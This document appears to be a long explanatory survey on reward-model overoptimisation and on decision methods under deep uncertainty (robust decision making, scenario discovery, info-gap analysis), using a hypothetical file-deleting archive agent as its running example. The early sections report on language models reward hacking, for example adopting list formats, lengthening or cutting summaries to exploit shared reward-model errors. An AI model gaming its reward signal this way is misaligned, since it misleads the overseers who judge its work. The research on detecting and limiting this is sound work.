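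The 25 models were almost equally accurate on comparisons like those in the training data, but they differed far more in which answer they scored highest. In the Reddit and assistant tasks, two models with different pretraining chose different answers from 16 candidates more than half the time. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked better than those whose members shared it. When the largest reward models selected Reddit summaries, a still larger reward model scored the selected summary above the original language model's in 90% of cases for an ensemble with different pretraining, 87.3% for one with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. The minimum rule was generally worse than the other rules.

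The members of even the more varied ensembles shared errors, which reinforcement learning exploited. In the data for the assistant task, about 8% of both the answers people preferred and those they rejected used a certain list format. After training against the ensemble, about half of the language model's answers used it. Training against three of the five members individually had the same effect. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. The news summaries, which the reward models scored for factual consistency, became shorter and left out numbers.

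Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in their training data. Far from that data, every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Suppose all three archive reward models had learned that nobody misses a file left unopened for a year, and each gave "bold" a score of 10. The mean, the minimum and the variance rule would then also give it 10, and the agent would delete the only copies of the letters. Agreement among the members is evidence of safety only to the extent that their errors are independent.

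Much of the later work reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025), which reviews several of these variants, mentions small trainable additions to one network and averaging the parameters of several reward models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes three scoring layers on top of one shared network, which led to gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models. But members that share a network have less opportunity to differ, and averaging the parameters of several models leaves a single model, so no disagreement remains. How the members come to differ therefore matters at least as much as the rule that combines them.

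### Penalising unfamiliar answers

If every member can be wrong together, a system needs some other sign that an answer lies outside what the reward model knows. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure how unfamiliar each answer is. Their method, "caution", needs only one reward model. Before producing a score, a reward model turns an answer into long lists of numbers in its intermediate layers. Yu and colleagues train a second network to predict one of these lists, using ordinary answers from the language model as examples. The predictions are accurate for typical answers and poor for unusual ones, so the prediction error can serve as a penalty:

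r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

T(x, y) is the actual list, P(x, y) is the predicted one, and the double bars stand for the distance between them.

They tested this using best-of-N on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, mostly with one reward model, OASST. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH-500 contains harder ones, and BigBench-Hard mixes difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell in the table below gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

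| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised the peak and prevented most of the later fall. On the two harder tests, the system did best when it chose the most typical answer without using the reward model. Yu and colleagues attribute this to false cues the reward model had learned, which dominated its scores on difficult questions. The penalty worked on the harder tests even though the second network was trained only on answers to GSM8K questions.

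Choosing the most typical answer was also better than choosing one at random. When N = 1, every method returns the same answer, so a random answer can't be much more accurate than the one chosen by the reward model alone at its peak.

The strength of the penalty mattered, though several settings worked well. In a separate comparison on GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 72.5% when the penalty's weight in the combined score was 0.2, 76.0% at 0.4, 80.2% at 0.6, and 81.0% at 0.8. It fell to 79.8% with the penalty alone. The best weight depends on how unreliable the reward model is for the task, which a designer may not know in advance.

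The choice of features mattered too. When the second network had to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's own features, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. A larger second network predicted the features more accurately but was slightly worse at preventing reward hacking, because it also learned to predict them for unusual answers.

In one example, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers to a question about laundry was long, wrong and not in the required format. The penalty moved it down to 996th. In another, the penalty raised a short, correct answer about a pet shop from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues note that the penalty favours answers in the expected format, so part of the gain may come from formatting rather than better reasoning.

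All these questions have short answers that a program can check, and the tests used one small language model. An unusual answer may be unusually good, and the penalty doesn't distinguish a clever new solution from a trick that fools the reward model.

### Limiting drift from the original model

Another approach restricts how far the whole distribution of answers may move. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound on how far best-of-N can fall short of a better policy. With scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

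C/N + ε√N

C is larger when the better policy relies on answers that the original model rarely gives, and ε is the reward model's typical error on the original model's answers. More candidates shrink the first term, since they are more likely to include a good answer. They also increase the second term, which doubles when N quadruples, since they are more likely to include a badly overrated answer. N therefore controls both how widely the method searches and how cautious it is, and no value of N is ideal for both.

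Huang and colleagues separate the two jobs. Their method chooses answers with probability

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · max(0, (r(x, y) − c)/β)

where c is a number that makes the probabilities add up to one. This formula maximises the expected score minus a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which punishes large increases in an answer's probability much more heavily than the KL divergence does. Suppose β = 0.1 and almost every answer scores 0, but one rare answer wrongly scores 1. A KL penalty of the same strength would let the probability of the rare answer grow by a factor of up to about 22,000. Under the chi-squared penalty, the factor is at most 11. For a fixed β, sampling more answers can never push the expected quality below a guaranteed level.

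In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the benefit of the cautious chi-squared method depended on the reward model. With the language model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K and N = 8,192, best-of-N with the weak OASST reward model left accuracy 5.6% below that of the original language model. The chi-squared method left it 0.9% above, within the margin of error. With the two largest reward models, both methods improved accuracy by 12% to 13%, and best-of-N was slightly ahead. A better reward model therefore helped much more than the chi-squared method did, even though the researchers used the best value of β for each comparison.

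Yu and colleagues consider this method too conservative, although Adam Block worked on both studies. A limit on drift restricts every unusual answer, whether or not its reward score is likely to be wrong. Their method penalizes individual answers instead, so it can spare an answer that is rare but has familiar features. But it loses much of the guarantee, since they prove their result only for a simplified setting with linear rewards.

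The ordinary KL penalty has weaker support. Gao and colleagues found that, for a given amount of drift, it raised the score from the smaller reward model but did not measurably improve the gold score. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, argue that it also restricts the language model too much, because it acts on the probability of each word or word fragment. They instead penalise answers whose internal features in the reward model lie far from those of the original language model's answers. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model were outliers in these features. This supports the idea behind caution, though in a different setting, because Miao and colleagues apply the penalty while the language model is still learning. Developers could also stop training when the share of outliers starts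 to rise.

An experiment in *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) suggests that caution early in training can make later reward hacking worse. The team trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on fixed comparisons, using three strengths of a penalty for drift. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three reward models and tracked how far its reward score exceeded its accuracy on GSM8K. Their measure of cumulative damage was 31.1 for the weakest penalty, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the strongest. They propose that a cautious start makes answers less varied, which leaves later training fewer ways to raise the score without exploiting the reward models.

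The evidence that caution backfires is thin. Three unrelated numbers would come out in increasing order one time in six. For most of training, the gap between reward score and accuracy was negative, which is the opposite of reward hacking by Sahoo and colleagues' definition. Their measure counts only the moments when the gap was positive. The three versions also began with almost equally varied answers, and the most cautious one became slightly more varied during later training, contrary to the proposed explanation. The experiment is still a good reason to test cautious training together with whatever training follows it.

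## Robust decision making: testing plans over many futures

The decision rules described so far choose one action from a fixed list. Robust decision making (RDM) instead starts with a plan that somebody is already considering. Analysts run the plan through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions and look for what its failures have in common. The people in charge then repair the plan, replace it or accept the risk.

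### A response to failed predictions

RDM grew out of arguments at RAND in the 1980s about computer models of combat. When Britain sent a task force to the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war before the ships arrived. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, and the sceptics asked what that insight was worth if nobody could trust the models' predictions.

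In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) suggested that planners ask which actions today would serve their long-term interests, instead of what the long-term future will bring. In their approach, planners can use a model that cannot predict the future to work out what would follow from each set of assumptions, and then compare plans across all of them.

Planners had good reason to want an alternative. Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014), in *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, note that nearly all 1970s projections of American energy use in 2000 were far too high. Between 1993 and 2010, economists gave ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the next year's economic growth in the United States. Growth fell outside the range in six of the 18 years, about three times as often as it should have. For Ghana, one climate model predicted 20% more rain by the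 end of the century and another predicted 30% less, so a water manager there could not get the forecast that traditional planning required.

Kalra and colleagues call predict-then-act planning "agree-on-assumptions" and RDM "agree-on-decisions". In RDM, analysts test each plan under everyone's assumptions, and people only need to agree on what to do. This would suit the office manager and the records office, who may never agree on the probability of G3 but still have to share an archive.

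### From a list of uncertainties to a database

An RDM study begins with a discussion among the people affected, who list four things. RAND's analysts label these X, L, R and M.

| | Water plan | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| X: uncertainties outside the planner's control | rainfall, population, price of imported water | what the manager wants |
| L: levers, or available actions | reservoirs, recycling, conservation | deleting, moving or keeping each kind of file |
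| R: relationships between actions and results | a model of rivers, aquifers and customers | the effect of each deletion, and its value under each goal |
| M: measures of success | cost, frequency of shortages | how good a result has to be for the manager |

A "future" is one complete set of assumptions about the uncertainties. Analysts run each plan in each future and store the results in a database. The archive table is a very small database of this kind.

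This step can take less computation for candidate goals than for climates. Analysts must rerun the model for a drier climate because it changes how much water reaches a reservoir. A different goal changes only the value of the result, so an agent can simulate "bold" once and score the outcome under thousands of reward functions.

In their 2003 book, Lempert and colleagues already varied values as well as facts. They applied RDM to global sustainable development and scored each strategy by four measures of human welfare. Some measures covered only the richer North, and some also counted the environment. No fixed strategy proved robust, so they turned to strategies that change as evidence arrives.

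### Scenario discovery

Once the database is complete, analysts look for the conditions under which a plan fails, a step they call scenario discovery. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan et al., 2015) describes these scenarios as sets of future states in which a proposed policy misses its goals. In ordinary scenario planning, people instead choose a few contrasting stories about the future, and the choice can look arbitrary.

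Suppose a plan for the archive fails if it is worth less than 1 to the manager. "Bold" then fails only under G3, so the designer should find out how much the manager cares about irreplaceable files. Asking whether she wants to keep recent records would not help decide whether "bold" is acceptable, because "bold" passes under both G1 and G2.

Nobody needs an algorithm to find a pattern in three columns. When there are thousands of futures and many uncertain inputs, analysts usually use PRIM, the patient rule induction method. PRIM describes failures with a "box", which is a list of limits on the inputs, such as "rainfall falls by at least 10% and import prices double". Analysts judge a box by two scores:

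coverage = failures inside the box / all failures

density = failures inside the box / all futures inside the box

A box with low coverage misses many of the failures, and a box with low density includes many futures in which the plan works. PRIM starts with a box that contains every future. According to the documentation of TMIP-EMAT, a toolkit for this kind of modelling, the algorithm tries trimming a slice from the box along each input and keeps the trimmed box with the greatest improvement. It repeats this until it reaches a stopping point. The "patient" in PRIM's name refers to the thinness of the slices. Trimming usually raises density, but it lowers coverage whenever it removes a failure.

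The archive can illustrate the trade-off if the manager may want a mixture of the three goals. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the weights on G1, G2 and G3, which add up to one. "Bold" is then worth

10w₁ + 6w₂ − 10w₃

If the agent samples all possible mixtures evenly, this is below 1 for about 38% of them. Two simple boxes describe these failures:

| Box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| weight on G3 above 0.3125 | 100% | 80% |
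| weight on G3 above 0.45 | 80% | 100% |

"Bold" never fails below a weight of 0.3125 and always fails above 0.45. Between these limits, the result also depends on the balance between G1 and G2. The designer should therefore ask about irreplaceable files first, and about recent records only if the answer falls in that range.

Real boxes are often harder to use. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for an open-source package, applies PRIM to 882 runs, of which 89 are of interest. The first box contains 45 runs, all of them of interest, so it has 100% density and 51% coverage. But it restricts six inputs, which is a lot for a committee to keep in mind. Analysts often accept lower density or coverage to get a box that restricts fewer inputs.

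RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* shows such a compromise. The district supplies agencies that serve about 19 million people. RAND tested the district's 2015 plan in 4,848 futures, which combined 101 climates with four projections of housing and water use and several assumptions about groundwater and imports. RAND first examined the 2,424 futures in which a large project to improve water imports goes ahead. The plan failed in 565 of these, meaning sizeable shortages became too frequent before 2035.

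One box had a single condition, high growth in demand, and a density of 58%. Since a quarter of the futures assumed high growth, the box contained about 350 failures, or roughly 62% coverage. The plan succeeded in the box's other futures because rainfall rose in all the supply regions. A more complicated box combined moderate growth, warming and slightly less local rain, but excluded futures in which other regions became much wetter. It had a density of 65% and covered more than half of the failures outside the high-growth box. RAND notes that analysts with different preferences could have balanced density and coverage differently.

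### Revising a water plan in Southern California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a smaller agency in the same region, went further and used the results to change its plan. In 2005 it got about half its water from a local aquifer, a third from imports and only 1% from recycling. Its long-range plan called for increasing groundwater use by 75% and recycling more than sixfold, but did not account for climate change.

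RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes how analysts tested the plan. According to projections from 21 climate models, winter rainfall in the wider region could rise by about 10% or fall by up to 20% by 2030, with a fall more likely. Climate scientists turned these projections into hundreds of sequences of monthly weather. The analysts combined these sequences with assumptions about urban development, groundwater, costs and delays in carrying out the plan, then ran a model of the region's water supply.

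The total cost was the cost of supplying water over 35 years plus the cost of any shortages. The highest total the agency considered acceptable was $3.75 billion, 20% more than it expected to pay if all its planning assumptions held. In one future, supply cost $3.4 billion and shortages another $1.9 billion.

The existing plan exceeded the limit in nearly 120 of 200 futures. The analysts included only futures in which rainfall declined, so this does not mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing. It performed well if the climate stayed the same or became wetter.

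Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, report what caused the failures. Of six uncertain factors, three mattered, and they led to high costs only in combination:

- rainfall fell by at least 10%
- the share of rain that soaked into the aquifers fell by at least 3%
- climate change reduced imports more than expected

The agency could therefore concentrate on a future in which its rain, groundwater and outside supply declined together. The analysts compared the original plan with eight revised versions. Under four of these, the agency would make extra investments immediately and then keep to a fixed schedule. Under the other four, it would check the margin between supply and demand every five years and add measures if the margin became too small. The table below gives the results for four of the nine plans.

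| Plan | Futures above the cost limit, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Original plan | nearly 120 |
| Original plan with regular updates | about 30 |
| Updates, faster recycling and more storage for dry years | 25 |
| All the extra investments immediately | almost none |

The agency chose the plan that failed in 25 futures, although making all the investments immediately would have failed in fewer. RAND explains that early action might take too much staff time and political capital. Neither was in the model, so the managers weighed these burdens against the remaining failures themselves. Cost was a lesser obstacle, because the agency expected many local sources to be cheaper than imported water. According to Lempert and colleagues, the analysis also helped to win over ratepayers who doubted climate change, since they could support the revised plan without accepting a climate forecast.

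The count has the same weakness as the satisficing rules. A future that exceeds the limit by a dollar counts as much as the one that costs $5.3 billion.

### Revising "bold" and showing the trade-offs

An archive designer could use scenario discovery in the same way. "Bold" fails because it destroys originals, so she could add a plan called "move", which copies any file without a duplicate to a spare drive and then deletes the same files as "bold". Suppose "move" is worth 8 under G1, 5 under G2 and 1 under G3, because copying takes time and the spare drive is old and not entirely safe. It is then good enough under every goal, and none of the earlier decision rules could have produced it.

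"Move" is at least as good as "hedge" under every goal, so "hedge" can be dropped. Choosing between "move" and "bold" still involves a trade-off. With the agent's probabilities, "bold" averages 6.8 and "move" 6.4, but with the records office's probabilities, "bold" averages 1.2 and "move" 4.6. If G1 stays twice as likely as G2, "move" has the higher average whenever the probability of G3 exceeds about 13%.

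The manager doesn't need an exact probability for G3. She can consider whether it is above or below 13%, or decide that 0.4 points is little to give up for a plan that the records office also accepts. Lempert and colleagues describe this as running a risk analysis backward. Analysts ask what someone would have to believe to prefer one option to another, instead of starting with probabilities and calculating the best option.

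One example comes from a 2007 debate over whether the United States should renew its federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors over thousands of runs and found that two mattered most for taxpayers: the likelihood of an attack causing losses above $40 billion, and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay for. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay for none of these losses. The guarantee saved money at almost any other level of compensation, and Congress renewed it.

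The agencies' error resembles treating one candidate goal as certain. They could calculate correctly and still give the wrong advice, because the result depended on an assumption about what other people would later want.

### Searching for plans by computer

People may overlook good plans, especially when a plan combines dozens of decisions. Many-objective RDM, which Kasprzyk and colleagues introduced in 2013, therefore uses a computer to generate plans. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* groups it with several other methods for deep uncertainty, including info-gap analysis, and notes that they are used most often in water planning.

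The search usually uses an evolutionary algorithm, which creates a set of plans, scores them on every objective, and makes new plans by combining and altering the better ones. It discards any plan that is "dominated", meaning that another plan is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. After many rounds, the remaining plans approximate the Pareto set, in which improving one objective means worsening another. Analysts then test these plans over many futures, use scenario discovery to find their weaknesses, and show decision makers the remaining trade-offs. Researchers have used this approach to help four neighbouring North Carolina cities with different objectives coordinate their water plans.

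If each candidate goal is an objective, the search would discard "hedge", which "move" dominates, and keep "bold", "move" and "wait". The choice of units would not affect this result, since doubling every value under G3, or adding 100 to each, cannot make "hedge" better than "move". Units also don't matter if the designer sets a separate pass mark for each goal, as long as she converts the mark along with the values. She could set a minimum amount of free space under G1 and a maximum number of lost originals under G3 without deciding how many gigabytes an original is worth.

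This only postpones the problem of units, because somebody must still choose between "bold" and "move", and that choice implies a view on how much disk space is worth the risk to the letters. Kalra and colleagues see the delay as an advantage. People who would never agree on the monetary value of a life, for example, can still compare plans if the analysis reports lives and money separately.

The search also becomes less useful as the number of objectives grows. A plan is not dominated if it beats each rival under at least one goal, which can differ from rival to rival, so with hundreds of sampled reward functions the search may discard very few plans. Many studies also search for plans using a single best-estimate future and test their robustness only afterwards, so a plan that is mediocre in that future but reliable in all the others may never be tested.

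### What an agent cannot borrow

RDM has no automatic rule for making the final choice. Kalra and colleagues stress that the analysis does not make decisions for people or supply a single "best" solution. Water managers revise their plans every few years, so they have time to hold workshops, but an agent that clears thousands of files cannot hold one for each deletion. If it has to act while the manager is away, it needs one of the earlier decision rules. It could choose the plan that passes under the most goals, but the result would depend on the threshold for passing and on how the designer sampled the goals.

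A designer can still use RDM before the agent starts work. She could test general policies, such as never deleting a file that has no duplicate, over many sampled goals and simulated archives. She and the manager would then choose one policy for the agent to follow in every case. Their choice would be only as good as the simulations, and the agent might meet kinds of files that neither had considered.

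Analysts can also use a computer to challenge the chosen policy. In an early RDM study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, analysts compared policies in 1,611 futures and concluded that a combination of taxes and subsidies was the most robust. They then used an algorithm to search the inputs they had not examined for futures that would overturn this conclusion, and found no plausible ones. A designer could similarly search for a reward function that fits the manager's behaviour but makes the chosen policy fail. Regan and Boutilier's imaginary adversary does a similar search, looking for the reward function under which the policy has the most regret. Neither search can find a goal that the designer's model cannot express.

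Scenario discovery also requires inputs that people can understand. People who manage water supplies know what a 10% fall in rainfall means and can monitor rainfall. The reward models in an ensemble may differ only in the random seeds used in training. If PRIM found that "bold" fails under the third and fifth models, the designer would not know what to ask the manager. She could instead have each model score a set of test cases, such as losing a signed lease to free a gigabyte, and use those scores as PRIM's inputs. A box such as "the model scores losing the lease below running out of space" would give her a question the manager could answer.

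## Info-gap analysis and the dispute over local robustness

Info-gap analysis starts from a single best estimate and measures how wrong that estimate can be before a plan stops being good enough, whereas robust decision making tests a plan in futures across the whole range that analysts consider plausible. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel and a co-author of "What Makes A Good Decision?", developed info-gap analysis for planners who have a model but cannot say how large its errors might be. Engineers, economists, ecologists and water managers have used it. Since 2006, its users and critics have argued, often bitterly, about whether its results are meaningful when the estimate is poor.

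### Horizon, threshold and robustness

An info-gap analysis has three parts:

- a best estimate of whatever is uncertain
- a family of nested sets around the estimate, each containing all the smaller ones
- a threshold for an acceptable result, as in satisficing

The size of a set is its "horizon of uncertainty", written here as h. At h = 0, the set contains only the estimate, and as h grows it takes in possibilities further away. The analyst doesn't assign probabilities to these possibilities or say how large h really is. An action's robustness is the largest horizon at which it still meets the threshold everywhere in the set:

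ĥ(a, τ) = max { h : V_g(a) ≥ τ for every g in U(h) }

Here U(h) is the set at horizon h, V_g(a) is the value of action a if possibility g is true, and τ is the threshold. Ben-Haim (2010) explains that the sets usually grow without limit, stopping only where the uncertain quantity has a natural bound, as a probability does at one.

For the archive, the agent can take G1 as its estimate, since G1 has the highest probability. Let U(h) contain every goal that is at least a share 1 − h of G1, with any mixture of the candidate goals making up the rest. At h = 0.2, for example, the manager's true goal could be 80% G1 and 20% G3. The sets stop growing at h = 1, when they contain every mixture. G3 is the worst replacement for both "bold" and "hedge", so the lowest values at horizon h are:

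- "bold": 10(1 − h) − 10h = 10 − 20h
- "hedge": 7(1 − h) + h = 7 − 6h
- "wait": 2

These match the formulas for Hurwicz's rule because G1 happens to be the best goal for both "bold" and "hedge". But the designer now chooses a threshold instead of a weight, and calculates the largest h at which each action still meets the threshold.

| Threshold | "bold" | "hedge" | "wait" | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
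| 8 | 0.10 | fails at the estimate | fails at the estimate | "bold" |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | fails at the estimate | "hedge" |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 1 | "wait" |

### What the crossings are for

An action's robustness curve shows how much error the action can tolerate at each threshold. The curves for "bold" and "hedge" cross at h = 0.21, where both actions have a lowest value of 5.7. Of the three actions, "bold" is the most robust at thresholds above 5.7, "hedge" between 2 and 5.7, and "wait" below 2.

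Crossings like this are the method's main practical output. To choose between "bold" and "hedge", the designer only needs to know whether the manager requires more or less than 5.7. Someone who would accept a result of 3 and someone who insists on 5 should both prefer "hedge".

In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), Ben-Haim calls this change of ranking "preference reversal". It is typical of what he calls an innovation dilemma, in which one option looks better than a familiar one but is much less certain. He recommends keeping the familiar option if it reliably meets the need. Otherwise, the risk of changing may be worth taking.

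A demanding threshold can therefore lead the method to favor a risky action. At a threshold of 8, it ranks "bold" first because the other actions cannot reach 8 even if the estimate is exactly right. But "bold" fails if more than a tenth of the manager's goal is G3. Ben-Haim leaves the analyst to judge how much robustness is enough. A designer who saw a robustness of 0.10 should probably lower the threshold or look for another plan.

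The crossing also depends on units. If the designer doubles every value under G3, the crossing moves from 5.7 to 6.4, so at a threshold of 6 the more robust action changes from "bold" to "hedge".

Ben-Haim pairs robustness with "opportuneness", the smallest horizon at which a wonderful result becomes possible:

min { h : V_g(a) ≥ w for some g in U(h) }

Here w is the level that counts as a windfall. In *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, Ben-Haim (2001) calls the two measures immunity to failure and immunity to windfall gain. Low immunity to windfall gain is good, because the estimate then has to be only slightly wrong for a windfall to be possible.

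With G1 as the estimate, no action can do better than expected, because none is worth more under another goal. Suppose the agent's estimate is G3 instead, and it would count a result of 5 as a windfall. "Hedge" could reach 5 if the true goal were two-thirds G1, and "bold" could if it were three-quarters G1, but "wait" never could. Opportuneness can then break ties. At a threshold of 1, "hedge" and "wait" both pass at every horizon from G3, but only "hedge" could also reach 5.

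### Water from the Sea of Galilee

*Info-Gap Models for Optimal Multi-Year Management of Regional Water Resources Systems* (2021) applies info-gap analysis to the water system around the Sea of Galilee, Israel's only natural surface reservoir of fresh water. Between 1976 and 2017, the trend in the lake's available water fell from 527 to 202 million cubic metres a year. Managers can make up a shortage with groundwater or water from the national system, but surface water is free and imported water costs 1.5 to 2.5 shekels per cubic metre.

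The uncertain quantity was the region's surface water inflow in each of the next three years. The researchers used the scenario with average total inflow, out of 30 equally likely ones, as the estimate. They measured the horizon in standard deviations of 150 million cubic metres, and the threshold was an annual budget. Managers had to set ten first-year quantities of groundwater and imports before knowing the inflow, but they could adapt all later decisions.

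The researchers compared three ways of fixing those quantities. A "nominal" policy was the best for the average scenario and used no imports. A "scenario-based" policy took the best quantities for each of the 30 scenarios and averaged them. A "robust" policy came from the info-gap model, with a budget of 400 million shekels. The table below gives the annual budget, in millions of shekels, that each policy needed to cope with three sizes of shortfall below the estimate.

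| Policy | Shortfall of 60 million m³ | 225 million m³ | 434 million m³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 268 | 520 | 1,500 |
| Scenario-based | 262 | 480 | 1,400 |
| Robust | 285 | 400 | 1,100 |

Of the three policies, the robust policy tolerated the largest shortfall at any budget above 307 million shekels and the smallest below that. A manager who can spend 400 million should therefore commit to more groundwater and imports in the first year, but one with 280 million should not. With a budget of 1,100 million shekels, protecting the river by requiring a flow of 200 million cubic metres a year in part of the upper Jordan cut the tolerable shortfall from 434 million to 219 million.

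The researchers then simulated 1,000 random futures with shortfalls of up to 225 million cubic metres. The robust policy never cost more than 400 million shekels, as the analysis had guaranteed, while the scenario-based policy exceeded that figure by up to 10% and the nominal policy by up to 25%. Average costs were much closer, at 308 million for the robust policy, 303 million for the scenario-based and 314 million for the nominal.

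The test favoured the robust policy because none of the simulated inflows was above the estimate. In wet years, managers who had already committed to imports would have paid for water they didn't need. The simulation confirms that the guarantee holds within the range the researchers chose, but it can't show whether that range was wide enough.

### Is it maximin under another name?

Ben-Haim's books describe info-gap as "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, disagreed so strongly that he began a campaign at the end of 2006 to contain info-gap's spread in Australia. His *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* calls it a "voodoo decision theory" for turning what may be a wild guess into a supposedly robust decision.

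One of his charges is that the method is only a special case of maximin. Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, proves this by making the horizon part of the decision. In effect, the agent plays a game in which it names both an action and a horizon h. An adversary then picks the worst goal in U(h). If the action still meets the threshold, the agent scores h, and otherwise it scores zero:

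max over a and h of min over g in U(h) of [ h if V_g(a) ≥ τ, otherwise 0 ]

A larger horizon can earn a higher score, but it gives the adversary more goals to choose from. At a threshold of 5, an agent that names "hedge" and a horizon of 0.3 scores 0.3, because the lowest value of "hedge" is then 5.2. If it names "hedge" and 0.4, the lowest value is 4.6 and it scores zero. Its best score with "hedge" is 0.33, which is the robustness of "hedge", and its best score with "bold" is 0.25. Maximin therefore always selects the most robust action in this game.

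Sniedovich (2010) adds in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* that the formula is equivalent to an established model called the radius of stability. That model dates from about 1960 and measures how far a system's parameters can move from their normal values before the system becomes unstable.

Ben-Haim replies that the two methods are different because they can lead to different decisions. A planner using maximin has to know the horizon and looks for the action with the best guaranteed result within it. A planner using info-gap has to know the threshold and looks for the action that meets it over the widest horizon. Suppose the agent believes that up to half of the manager's goal may differ from G1. At h = 0.5, the lowest values are 0 for "bold", 4 for "hedge" and 2 for "wait", so maximin chooses "hedge". If the manager needs at least 8, info-gap chooses "bold", because no other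 action could ever reach 8.

Ben-Haim fixes the horizon and applies maximin to the values of the actions, whereas Sniedovich lets the agent choose the horizon and applies maximin to a score that depends on it, so Ben-Haim's example is correct but does not refute the theorem. Ben-Haim accepts that a theorist can always describe an info-gap choice as maximin by assuming a suitable belief about the horizon, but he objects that real decision-makers cannot adjust their beliefs to fit the answer.

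The theorem is correct, and it refutes the claim that info-gap is radically new. This matters more for the history of decision theory than for a planner, who may still prefer stating a threshold to stating a horizon. Sniedovich himself says that the method's flaw is not its use of maximin.

### Does it look far enough?

Sniedovich argues that the analysis is flawed because it examines only the neighbourhood of one estimate. Suppose the archive agent is unsure how many gigabytes an original is worth to the manager. It guesses 5, and finds that a plan stays good enough until the figure exceeds 20. The plan's robustness is 15, whether the true figure could be as high as 25 or 25,000. Sniedovich proves more generally that once the range of possibilities extends slightly beyond the most robust action's horizon, widening it further cannot change the result. He calls the unexamined region "No Man's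 Land".

This matters because Ben-Haim recommends the method for cases in which the estimate may be very bad. Sniedovich gives an example in which an investor divides money between two investments with uncertain future values and requires a return of 10. If the investor estimates that a unit of the first will be worth 16 and a unit of the second 14, the most robust portfolio puts 60% of the money in the first. If both estimates are 20, it splits the money equally. As the first estimate rises from 10 to 20 and the second falls from 20 to 10, the share in the first investment goes from nothing to everything.

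Moving the estimate from G1 to each of the other goals applies the same test to the archive. The table shows the robustness of each action at a threshold of 5.

| Estimate | "bold" | "hedge" | "wait" | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | fails at the estimate | "hedge" |
| G2 | 0.06 | 0 | fails at the estimate | "bold" |
| G3 | fails at the estimate | fails at the estimate | fails at the estimate | none |

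The three estimates lead to three different recommendations. If the estimate is G3, no action meets the threshold, so the designer should look for a new plan or accept a lower one. An agent that started from G1 would never learn this. It would correctly report that "hedge" can tolerate an error of a third, but "hedge" is worth only 1 if the manager's goal is G3.

The choice is not always so unstable. At a threshold of 2, "wait" is the most robust action from all three estimates.

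#### Replies to the charge

Ben-Haim accepts that changing the estimate will usually change the decision. He denies that this makes the analysis local, because the nested sets keep expanding and the analyst never assumes that the estimate is correct. In his 2012 article, he says that Sniedovich "misses the point". The greater an action's robustness, the wider the range around the estimate over which the analyst is justified in having confidence in it.

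The expanding sets do not answer the objection, because the calculation for each action stops at the first horizon where the action can fail, and larger sets have no effect on its score. The argument about large and small robustness is better, but to decide whether 0.33 is large, a designer needs some idea of how far the manager's goal might be from G1. The method is meant for people who lack that information.

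Ben-Haim also argues that the most robust action is often the one most likely to succeed, even if nobody knows the probabilities. In the simplest case, one option has a certain result, as "wait" does. If the manager needs no more than 2, "wait" is sure to succeed. If she needs more, it is sure to fail, and any other action is at least as likely to succeed. He cites theorems that extend this, under particular conditions, to options whose results are less certain.

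Those conditions do not hold in general. At a threshold of 5.5, "hedge" is more robust than "bold" from G1, by 0.25 to 0.23. But "bold" passes under both G1 and G2, which together have probability 0.9 in the agent's reward posterior, while "hedge" passes only under G1, which has probability 0.6. The more robust action is less likely to pass here because the robustness calculation accounts for a small share of G3 but not for how well "bold" does under G2.

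A plan can also fail in a small region near the estimate and succeed almost everywhere else. Its robustness will then be low, and the method may prefer a plan that fails over most of the range. Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, quotes a similar warning from Sprenger, who thinks robustness curves can mislead in climate science because the conditions under which an action is acceptable may form irregular regions. In the archive, values change in proportion to the mixture of goals, so a plan cannot have such an isolated region of failure.

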